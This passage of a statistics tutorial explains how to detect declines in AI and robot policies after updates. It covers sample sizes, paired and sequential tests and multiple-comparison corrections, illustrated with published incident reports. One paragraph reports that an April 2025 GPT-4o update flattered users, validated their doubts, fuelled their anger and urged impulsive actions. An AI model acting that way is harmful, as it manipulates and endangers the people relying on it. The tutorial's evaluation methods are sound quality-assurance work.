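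degradation = (best − current)/(best − the lower of current and mean)

Here "current" is the average score of the latest policy, "best" is the highest average score of any policy so far in the run, and "mean" is the average over all policies so far. Suppose the best policy scored 90 and the mean is 50. A current policy that scores 80 has a degradation of (90 − 80)/(90 − 50) = 0.25. One that scores 50 or less has a degradation of 1, and a new best has a degradation of 0.

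Echevarrieta and colleagues trained policies with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, using 30 training seeds per task, and scored every policy from the same 500 starting states. The median degradation was 0.02 for landing a spacecraft, between 0.10 and 0.32 for five other tasks, and 0.44 for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. At a typical point in the Walker2d runs, the latest policy had lost almost half of the best policy's lead over the average policy.

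Degradation tended to be higher in the more complex environments, but seven environments are too few to establish a pattern. The environments differed most at the start of training, before policies consistently outperformed random behaviour, so a high median does not necessarily mean that a finished policy has declined.

These results matter because many training programs return the last policy. They could instead pause regularly for separate test trials and return the policy that does best in them. Echevarrieta and colleagues ran five trials at each pause and limited testing to about a fifth of the resources used for training. Excluding ties, the selected policy beat the last one in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25 and in all of them when it was 0.75 or higher.

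Degradation is calculated from an average over starting states, so it can miss a masked decline. Because every policy is tested on the same 500 states, comparing the policies state by state can reveal one.

### Weights, serving and instructions

Users of a deployed model may notice a decline even though its developer has not retrained it. The outputs they see depend on the model's weights (the parameters set by training), the serving system that runs the model and routes requests to it, and the instructions and settings that the developer adds to each request. A tester can look for the cause of a decline by changing one of these at a time and rerunning the same items. When only the serving system differs, the comparison is the same-model control described above, so flips beyond the usual number point to a fault in serving.

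Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which serving was at fault. On 5 August, the company's system began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

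The effects of the fault varied by platform and by user. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

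When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered the overall success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. Splitting results by server type would have shown the problem. Anthropic could later work out how many requests were sent to the wrong servers, by hour and by platform, but it had no reliable quality scores to compare the two groups of servers. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

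Two other faults overlapped with the routing fault. A wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Neither fault affected the Amazon or Google platforms, so a split by platform and hardware would have separated them from the routing fault. Without that split, the complaints looked random. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

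In April 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes none of the complaints to new model weights, and the API was unaffected. Each change affected different traffic at a different time, so the combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It had already split its internal test results by reasoning setting and found slightly worse results at medium effort, a decline it judged acceptable for the gain in speed. The tests could not show how much users would mind the decline, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

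On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning a single time when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Splitting the results by whether a session had been idle for over an hour would reveal the decline. That label was available in principle, because the software had to detect idle time to trigger the deletion. But Anthropic's tests missed this uncommon case, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

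The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and introduced it on 16 April together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing Opus 4.6 before that date with Opus 4.7 after it would have mixed the effects of new weights and new instructions. Anthropic later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Splitting the results by evaluation and by line of the instructions revealed the problem, but the original set of evaluations did not include the one that showed the drop.

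OpenAI's best-known withdrawn update involved new weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it makes such updates by training a base model further, starting with examples of ideal responses. OpenAI had already made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

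ChatGPT's hidden instructions may have changed as well. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found differences. If the claim is true, comparing the two periods would not show how much of the behaviour came from the weights. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training and instructions.

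The most useful split would have been by kind of conversation, with both versions answering the same messages from people who were angry, doubtful or about to do something rash. OpenAI had both versions, so it could have run this comparison. Existing records of user feedback were less suitable. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Splitting short-term ratings more finely can't reveal such changes.

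They may also count the fault as a success. If people approve of a flattering answer, the sycophantic version will score well in the conversations where it does most harm. Evaluators would then need a separate score for sycophancy to reveal the decline. OpenAI could have based this score on its published guidelines for model behaviour, which a former OpenAI safety researcher told Fortune include a whole section against sycophancy.

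## How many trials a subgroup decline needs

A subgroup's win rate will often drop a little after an update even if the new version plays as well as the old one. Testers need a way to tell such a drop from a real decline, and enough trials for a real decline to show.

### Significance and power

A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. The tester reports a change if the p-value falls below the significance level, a limit set beforehand and usually 5%. A two-sided test can detect changes in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect only a decline.

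Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. A sample size guide from the business school Wharton (2021) gives 80% as a common benchmark. A test with 80% power and a 5% significance level misses a real change of that size 20% of the time, but raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That balance suits researchers who want to avoid announcing false discoveries. A developer checking an update may prefer the opposite balance, because a false alarm leads to some extra trials, while a missed decline reaches users.

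Small tests can miss large declines. Suppose a policy's true win rate against easy opponents drops from 95% to 80%, and the old and new versions each play 20 games against them. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the drop less than a third of the time, so the lack of a significant difference would be weak evidence that the policy is as good as before.

### From the size of a decline to the number of trials

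For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each version needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the old and new versions. The square root of the bracket divided by n is the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates. To be significant, a measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of measured differences to pass that limit, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total, and 2.80 squared is about 7.85. Raising the power to 95% changes the constant to 13.0, which means two thirds more trials.

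The table applies the formula to four changes. The last column gives the total number of trials per version if the subgroup makes up 20% of the test.

| Change in success rate | Trials per version | Total if the subgroup is 20% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 73 | 365 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 | 2,160 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,531 | 7,655 |
| 58.0% to 61.6% (aggregate) | about 2,910 | |

Smaller declines take more trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference in win rates. The number of trials also depends on the starting win rate: detecting a five-point fall from 60% takes 3.5 times as many as detecting one from 95%, because results vary most when a policy succeeds about half the time.

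The first and last rows come from the invented update that won fewer games against easy opponents but more games overall. Detecting the 15-point decline takes 365 games per version, and detecting the 3.6-point overall rise takes about 2,910. A developer with enough games to detect the overall rise would have about eight times as many as needed to detect the decline, but would still have to split the results to see the decline.

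A tester who can choose the opponents needs to play only 73 games against easy ones and can skip the extra games in the last column. The tester must then weight each subgroup by its real share when calculating the aggregate.

The tester also has to choose p₂ before running the test. A small pilot test gives too noisy an estimate to be useful, so it is better to base p₂ on the smallest decline worth catching. The formula assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not.

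Small tests can give misleading scores and rankings. Verma first compared saved copies of a search agent, a language model that looks up answers, on about 36 questions per dataset. On 500 questions, the leading copy's score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on one dataset and from 41.7% to 35.0% on another. Copies with similar scores changed rank, but the fifth version of the training method remained the best. On 36 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way, larger than most of the gaps between the copies.

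If two copies are each tested on their own 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 6.2 points, and the test would detect a drop from 50% to 45% only 35% of the time. Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing between copies and argues that this is enough to reveal a 5-point difference because the margin of error is 4.4 points. That margin applies to a single score, so the argument is too optimistic when each copy gets its own questions.

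More questions don't correct for differences in procedure either. The best version averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, though both used 500 questions per dataset. Verma lists possible causes, including different questions or a different way of extracting the answers, but has not resolved the discrepancy.

### Success rates near 0% or 100%

The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when a version almost always succeeds or almost always fails. For a fall from 100% to 50%, it gives 8 trials per version, but an exact test, which adds up the probabilities of the possible results directly, would detect the fall only 36% of the time with that many trials. For a fall from 100% to 0%, the formula gives zero trials.

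A common rule of thumb is to trust the formula only if each version is expected to have at least five successes and five failures. The 73 trials for a fall from 95% to 80% don't quite meet this condition, because the old version would fail only about four times. An exact test would need nearly 90 trials.

If a policy never fails during a test, the tester can still put a limit on its failure rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about

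3/n

If a policy's true failure rate is f, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A policy that succeeds in all 20 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 15% (13.9% by exact calculation). The two DexHoldem policies that picked up every card had this result. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one failure is allowed.

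### Faults that affect few requests

Aggregate results are especially poor at revealing a severe fault in a small subgroup. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of one model's requests. The company did not publish success rates for those requests, so suppose the fault cut their success rate from 80% to 40%.

The overall success rate would then fall from 80% to 79.68%. Detecting this fall would take about 247,000 requests per version. If the tester splits the requests by server, the difference to detect is between 80% and 40%, which takes about 20 requests per group, or 28 with an exact test. A random sample of 2,500 requests would contain about 20 affected ones. The tester would need to score only those 20 and another 20 from healthy servers, because the tester can identify each request's group from the server logs.

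If a fault affects a share s of requests, the overall decline is s times the decline among the affected requests. Detecting the decline in the overall average therefore takes about 1/s² times as many requests as detecting it among the affected requests alone. Finding enough affected requests by random sampling takes only 1/s times as many requests as the affected group must contain. For a share of 0.8%, these factors are 15,625 and 125.

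A rare fault becomes visible in the aggregate only if it spreads to more cases. At its peak, the routing fault affected 16% of requests. Under the same assumption, this would have lowered the overall success rate from 80% to 73.6%, and about 680 requests per version would have been enough to detect the drop.

### Testing both versions on the same items

The formula assumes each version gets its own trials. Testing both versions on the same items usually takes far fewer trials, because items that both versions solve or both fail cancel out.

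Suppose an update lowers a policy's success rate from 80% to 77%. The new version fails 6% of items that the old one solved and solves 3% that the old one failed. With separate items, detecting the decline takes about 2,940 trials per version. With the same items, the number of pairs is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²]/(b − c)²

where b is the share of items lost and c is the share gained. This gives about 780 pairs, roughly a quarter as many.

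Pairing helps only to the extent that the versions tend to succeed on the same items. If their results were unrelated, the new version would lose 0.80 × 0.23 = 18.4% of items and gain 0.20 × 0.77 = 15.4%, and the paired formula would also give 2,940. Random flips between repeated runs of the same version reduce the benefit because they make the two versions' results less related.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard way to analyse such pairs. It ignores every item on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With 12 losses and 3 gains, the p-value is the chance that 15 tosses will split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3, which is 3.5%. With larger numbers, a tester can calculate

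(losses − gains)²/(losses + gains)

and call the change significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. In the invented update with 60 negative flips and 80 positive ones among 1,000 tasks, the result is 400/140 = 2.9. The two-point rise could therefore be chance.

For robots, the tester can pair trials by starting both versions from the same arrangement of objects. Krishnamachari recommends running the two versions in random order within each pair. If one version always ran in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in temperature or in the equipment could look like a difference between the versions.

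### A drop of 0.3 points

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, usually by storing its numbers with fewer bits. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether compression had made models worse. They tested 13 altered versions of four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The benchmarks had 541 to 12,032 questions each and 25,282 in total. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they left out the 5,000 mathematics problems because of a fault in reading its answers, leaving 20,282 questions.

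As a control, Kübler and colleagues reran an uncompressed model, then changed the serving software, the number of processors and the type of processor. Even with greedy decoding, tiny rounding differences changed some answers, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped. Losses and gains nearly balanced, and none of the tests flagged a decline.

The number of flips alone doesn't reliably indicate a decline. One compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, and another had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. Their flip rates were 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second version got significantly worse, by 0.79 points.

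The smallest drop that the test flagged on the pooled questions was 0.29 points, for the 70-billion-parameter model, which had 453 losses and 395 gains (p = 0.025). The evidence for this decline is weaker than the paper suggests when it says such drops can be "confidently attributed to actual degradations". The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value just above 0.05. With 13 versions tested, one or two borderline results could also be false alarms.

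A test that flagged a measured drop of 0.29 points will not reliably detect true drops of that size. By the paper's power formula, a test on 20,282 questions with a flip rate of 4.2% has a 64% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.29 points. The true drop has to be about 0.36 points for that chance to reach 80%.

Pooling can also hide a decline on a single benchmark. One compressed model was only 0.11 points worse overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 losses and only 4 gains among 1,192 questions. Kübler and colleagues have a separate test for such cases. It compares the strongest evidence of decline on any one benchmark with the strongest found across six benchmarks in simulations where nothing has changed. This test flagged the model (p = 0.014). In their other simulations, it was the most powerful test when only one benchmark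 declined, while the pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark did.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving time by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran an uncompressed model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness added and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result every time. Removing these questions almost halved the test but kept 86% of the flips in one compressed model and 89% in another. This is risky for anyone looking for declines on easy items, because the removed questions include every one that the uncompressed model solved all ten times. The shorter test would miss a new failure on any of them.

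### Showing that two subgroups changed differently

A tester who finds a decline on large maps may want to claim that the update did more harm there than on small maps. Statisticians call such a difference between two changes an interaction. Estimating it takes more data than estimating either change alone because both changes have sampling error.

Suppose each version plays N games, half on large maps and half on small ones, and let v be the variance of a single result. The variances are then approximately:

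- 2v/N for the overall change
- 4v/N for the change on one kind of map
- 8v/N for the difference between the two changes

The last variance is four times the first, so detecting a difference between the maps takes four times as many games as detecting an overall change of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the overall change, it takes 16 times as many, because halving an effect quadruples the number of games needed. Detecting an overall fall from 60% to 55% takes 1,531 games per version. Showing that the changes on the two maps differ by 5 points takes about 6,100, and showing that they differ by 2.5 points takes about 24,500. Unequal subgroups require even more games. If large maps account for only 20% of games, the factor of 4 becomes 6.25.

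The figure of 16 comes from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018), which uses the example of a study with 80% power to detect an overall effect. An interaction half that size would be only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the study would detect it about 11% of the time. An estimate in the right direction would have to be at least 2.8 times the true size to reach significance.

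Sample sizes for medical trials rise just as steeply. In a table from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, detecting an interaction takes 664 participants if it is twice as large as the main effect and 10,624 if it is half as large.

When one subgroup gets worse and another gets better, the difference between their changes is always larger than the overall change. Masked declines therefore don't fit the assumption that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which Gelman's 2023 follow-up calls reasonable. In the invented update, the win rate fell 15 points against easy opponents and rose 12 against hard ones, a difference of 27 points, while the overall win rate rose by only 3.6. About 72 games per version against each kind of opponent would be enough to show that the two changes differed.

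The factor of 4 also depends on how the tester measures the difference. *Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019) points out that the factor disappears under another common definition, which measures how far each subgroup's change lies from the average change. Two subgroups of equal size whose changes lie 5 points on either side of the average are 10 points apart, and detecting that gap takes no more data than detecting an overall change of 5 points.

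Testers sometimes skip the extra trials and just check which declines are significant, which can mislead them. Suppose each version has 200 trials on each kind of map, and the win rate falls from 60% to 50% on large maps (p = 0.04) and from 60% to 52% on small maps (p = 0.11). The two declines differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 7 points, so the results don't show that the update harmed only play on large maps, even though only that decline is significant.

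Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this mistake very common and says it makes studies with too few participants appear to work. In one of its examples, a two-group experiment has 100 participants. Showing that another condition reduces the effect by 70% would take 800 participants, because the new experiment needs twice as many groups and four times as many people in each.

Most release checks don't need to establish an interaction. To find out whether the policy got worse on large maps, the tester only has to compare the two versions on those maps.

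### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary test, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer seems clear raises the rate of false alarms. A tester who checks for significance at the 5% level after each fifth of the trials, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Adding trials because the first batch was inconclusive causes the same problem.

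Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. The oldest kind, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses. Suppose a new chess program wins either 50% or 55% of its decisive games against the old one. Each win adds ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095 to a running total, and each loss subtracts ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.105. The test accepts the 55% hypothesis if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which would take 31 games if the new program won every one, and the 50% hypothesis if it reaches −2.94. These limits keep the error rate at about 5% in each direction.

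Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a sequential test for robot policies, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk evenly over them. For every possible pair of success counts, it calculates in advance whether the tester should stop or continue. The table shows how soon STEP would have reached a decision on results the researchers had already collected.

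| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per side | STEP's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | After 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | After 8 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Placing a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | After 36 |
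| Placing an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | After 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | After 225 |

The three simulated comparisons took 392 trials per policy instead of 1,500. The better of two older sequential methods would have needed 554. The spill and carrot comparisons each tested a single policy in two environments, so a sequential test can also reduce the number of trials needed when results are split by environment.

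Sequential tests save few trials when the difference is small. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the carrot comparison would need a budget of about 500 trials per side, and the two-proportion formula gives a similar number, 446. Many robot studies use 10 to 60 trials.

Partial credit can shorten a test further. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a comparison of two robot policies, one trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, the other trained from scratch on a single task. The original comparison used 2,000 simulated trials and 500 on real robots. With each trial scored as a success or failure, sequential tests would have saved 25% to 35% of the simulated trials and 16% to 25% of the real ones. With each trial scored by the share of steps completed, they would have saved about 70% of the simulated trials and 45% of the real ones.

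Comparing partial credit takes even fewer trials, but it measures something different from the success rate. On two of the five real tasks, the test found a difference in partial credit but none in the success rate. A policy may complete more steps without finishing the task more often, which doesn't help a user who needs the task finished.

The chess program Stockfish uses sequential tests for routine updates. Volunteers' computers play games between the current version and a proposed one on a system called Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system uses a generalized sequential probability ratio test, which estimates unknown quantities from the results instead of requiring the tester to know them. Fishtest also analyses games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. *Fishtest Mathematics* reports that this needs substantially fewer games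 than counting each game separately as a win, draw or loss.

Even so, a test can run very long. In the forum post *SPRT questions*, Blass described a Fishtest run that was still undecided after 233,707 games. The proposed version had won 50.6% of the decisive games, and the running total was only 0.72. Tests tend to take longest when the true strength lies between the two hypotheses, according to a reply in another thread, *A question about SPRT*. Moving the hypotheses closer together also lengthens a test. Simulations by Ajedrecista, in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, suggest that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

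Fishtest also automatically checks one kind of subgroup, the results from each volunteer's computer. It uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts differ from their expected values, to find computers whose results differ significantly from the rest.

Stopping a test early leaves fewer trials in each subgroup. The towel test used five starting positions with ten trials each. Stopping after 19 trials would have left about four per position, too few to find a decline at any of them. A tester who cares about particular subgroups should run a sequential test on each of them, or set a minimum number of trials per subgroup before the overall test may stop. The measured difference at an early stop also tends to be too large, because a lucky streak makes the test stop sooner.

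## False alarms from searching many subgroups

A significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. An evaluator who splits a policy's results by map, difficulty and opponent can easily make 20 comparisons. If they are independent and the update changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Half of all false alarms are apparent gains, so the chance of at least one apparent decline is 40%.

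Chance can also produce large differences between subgroups. Suppose a policy has a true win rate of 60% in each of 20 subgroups and plays 50 games in each. The standard error of each observed win rate is 6.9 points, and the lowest of 20 such results falls, on average, 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The worst observed win rate will therefore average about 47%, and the best about 73%. If two equally good versions of the policy each play these games, the largest apparent decline in any subgroup from one version to the other will average about 18 points.

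### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and streptokinase in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) reports that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. Aspirin cut the odds of such a death by 23%.

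According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of the *Lancet* wanted to publish a table of results by subgroup. The researchers agreed on condition that the first line compared patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra, but lowered them by 28% for everyone else.

EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, from a group that analyses breast cancer trials, gives the death counts. Among Gemini and Libra patients, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on the placebo. Among the others, 654 and 869 died. (The table prints 564 instead of 654, but the trial's total of 804 deaths on aspirin requires 654.)

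The gap between the two groups is about three standard errors, so it would be significant even in an interaction test. But that test is valid only if nobody used the results to choose the groups. There are 66 ways to pick two star signs out of 12, and EBCTCG uses this pair as an example of groups chosen after seeing the data.

In the same trial, aspirin seemed not to help two medical subgroups: diabetics and people who had already had a heart attack. These subgroups differed from the rest about as much as Gemini and Libra did, and either result might have convinced a doctor. The researchers thought the result for people with a previous heart attack was implausible, because aspirin had cut the rate of further heart attacks in those patients from 4.5% to 2.6%.

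Chance patterns also tend to shift to different subgroups when the analysis changes. In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the drug atenolol seemed to cut deaths in the first two days by 71% for people born under Leo, the only star sign with a significant benefit. Over the first eight days, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant benefit.

### Naming subgroups and correcting for their number

One remedy is to name the subgroups before the test. The ISIS-2 protocol named three main analyses and seven subsidiary ones. Naming 20 subgroups in advance fixes the number of comparisons and stops the evaluator from choosing the most striking ones afterwards, but it doesn't make false alarms any rarer. It also leaves out subgroups that nobody thought to name. Few testers would have listed "sessions idle for more than an hour" before the Claude Code bug that affected only those sessions.

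An evaluator who knows the number of comparisons can correct for it. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 subgroups, each result must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

The correction makes real declines harder to detect. With 20 subgroups, detecting a fall from 95% to 80% with 80% power requires 138 trials per subgroup for each version, compared with 73 without the correction. With only 73, the power drops to about 42%. The number needed per subgroup rises slowly as subgroups are added (173 trials for 100 subgroups), but every subgroup needs its own trials, so 20 subgroups require 2,760 trials per version.

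The Holm method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, tests the first at 0.05/20, the second at 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of discoveries that are false. For 20 subgroups and a target rate of 5%, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/20. It then reports that subgroup and every one before it in the list. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented test of 20 subgroups.

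| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the evaluator would report all five subgroups. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, and Bonferroni and Holm keep one.

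The choice of correction can determine whether a result counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 language models. Six of them were between a new measure, Recovery, and existing benchmarks. Three of these six were significant both without a correction and after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none were significant after the Holm correction.

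With the less strict method, some reported declines will be false. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) explains that at a 5% rate, at most about 5% of the reported findings should be false. That is an average over many evaluations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one list of four. For a release check, a few false leads are usually acceptable because the developer can run more trials. Someone who publicly claims that a rival's policy fails on large maps should use the stricter method.

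Evaluators also have to decide which tests to correct together. Dividing 20 subgroups into four families of five and correcting each family separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claims they support, "not by convenience", and applies a single correction to the 16 tests behind its main claims.

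Comparing several policies adds more tests. Five policies make ten pairs, and comparing each pair in 20 subgroups takes 200 tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) applies a Bonferroni correction to every pair of robot policies it compares. *AnyRank* (2026) aims to rank policies with fewer runs by choosing which policy to run next, since some pairs need much less evidence than others.

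A claim that one policy is better on every task needs no correction for multiple tests. Snyder and colleagues tested three simulated robot tasks at the 1% level each and used Bonferroni to put the overall risk of error at 3%. But they would claim success only if all three tests were significant. If that claim is false, the policy is no better on at least one task. That task's test has at most a 1% chance of a significant result, so the risk of wrongly claiming success is also at most 1%.

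Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real declines harder to detect. A developer who finds no significant decline after correcting for 200 comparisons therefore has even weaker evidence than usual that the policy is as good as before. Confidence intervals show how much uncertainty remains. For intervals that must all hold at once, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, a close relative of Bonferroni, when there are fewer than 100 observations. With 20 subgroups of 50 games each and a 60% win rate, this correction widens the approximate margin of error from 14 percentage points to 21.

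### Confirmation on fresh trials

Running new trials is often an easier way to remove false alarms. If a subgroup's win rate was 47% only through bad luck, it should be around 60% in another 50 games.

Suppose a developer first plays 50 games per version in each of 20 subgroups, then retests the three with the largest falls. With a Bonferroni correction for three tests, detecting a fall from 95% to 80% takes 97 fresh games per version in each. The total is 1,291 games per version, less than half of the 2,760 needed to test every subgroup with the same power as the retests. However, a subgroup with a real decline may not be among the three retested. If the other 19 subgroups stay at 95%, a subgroup that has fallen to 80% will be retested more than 90% of the time, and the whole procedure will detect the decline about 75% of the time.

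The fresh trials should use new tasks or starting positions where possible. Their results must stay separate from those of the first comparison, because pooling the two batches would reintroduce the lucky or unlucky results.

### Testing for a change of sign

To claim that an update helped in one subgroup and hurt in another, an evaluator needs evidence for both directions. An ordinary interaction test doesn't provide it, because gains of 2 and 20 points also differ. Gail and Simon published a test for a change of sign in 1985. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, give its null hypothesis as no change of sign: every effect is zero or positive, or every effect is zero or negative. The test works as follows:

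1. For each subgroup, divide the change by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the subgroups that improved, and separately for those that declined.
3. Take the smaller sum, Q. Conclude that the sign changes if Q exceeds a cutoff, which for two subgroups at the 5% level is 2.71.

In the invented example, the update's win rate fell from 95% to 80% against easy opponents and rose from 30% to 42% against hard ones. If each version played 200 games against each kind of opponent, the standard error is 3.2 points for the 15-point fall and 4.8 points for the 12-point rise. Dividing each change by its standard error and squaring the result gives 21.7 for the fall and 6.3 for the rise. The smaller value exceeds the threshold of 2.71, so the evidence supports a change of sign between the two groups (p = 0.006).

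With 72 games instead of 200, Q would be only 2.3 (p = 0.065). That many games would usually be enough to show that the two changes differed, but not enough to show that the policy improved against hard opponents.

For k subgroups, Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, provides code for the p-value:

p = sum over h from 1 to k − 1 of [C(k − 1, h)/2^(k−1)] × P(χ²ₕ > Q)

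Here C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from k − 1, and χ²ₕ is the sum of h squared standard normal variables. With two subgroups, the p-value is half the chance that a squared standard normal variable exceeds Q.

The p-value can depend on how researchers measure the effect. In Gail and Simon's example of four patient groups, Held's formula gives p = 0.09 when the effect is the difference in the share of patients free of disease after three years, and p = 0.03 when it is the relative hazard, a ratio of event rates.

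The Gail–Simon test often misses real changes of sign. Boos and colleagues consider a trial with ten equal subgroups, large enough to detect the average benefit 80% of the time. If one subgroup is harmed by as much as the average patient benefits, the test has at most a 22% chance of detecting the change of sign. With two such subgroups, the chance is at most 35%. In one of their simulations, an ordinary interaction test detected a difference between subgroups 77% of the time, while the Gail–Simon test detected the change of sign 4% of the time. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* calls the test biased as well as weak. The 4% detection rate illustrates the bias because it is below the test's 5% significance level.

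A developer should therefore not release an update just because this test's result was not significant. A one-sided version suits a release check better. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes it as a test of the hypothesis that all the differences are positive, so it can provide evidence of harm without also requiring evidence of a benefit elsewhere.

### Pulling small subgroups toward the rest

Shrinkage takes a different approach by adjusting the estimates themselves. A subgroup with few trials gives a noisy win rate, so the evaluator moves it toward what the rest of the data predict:

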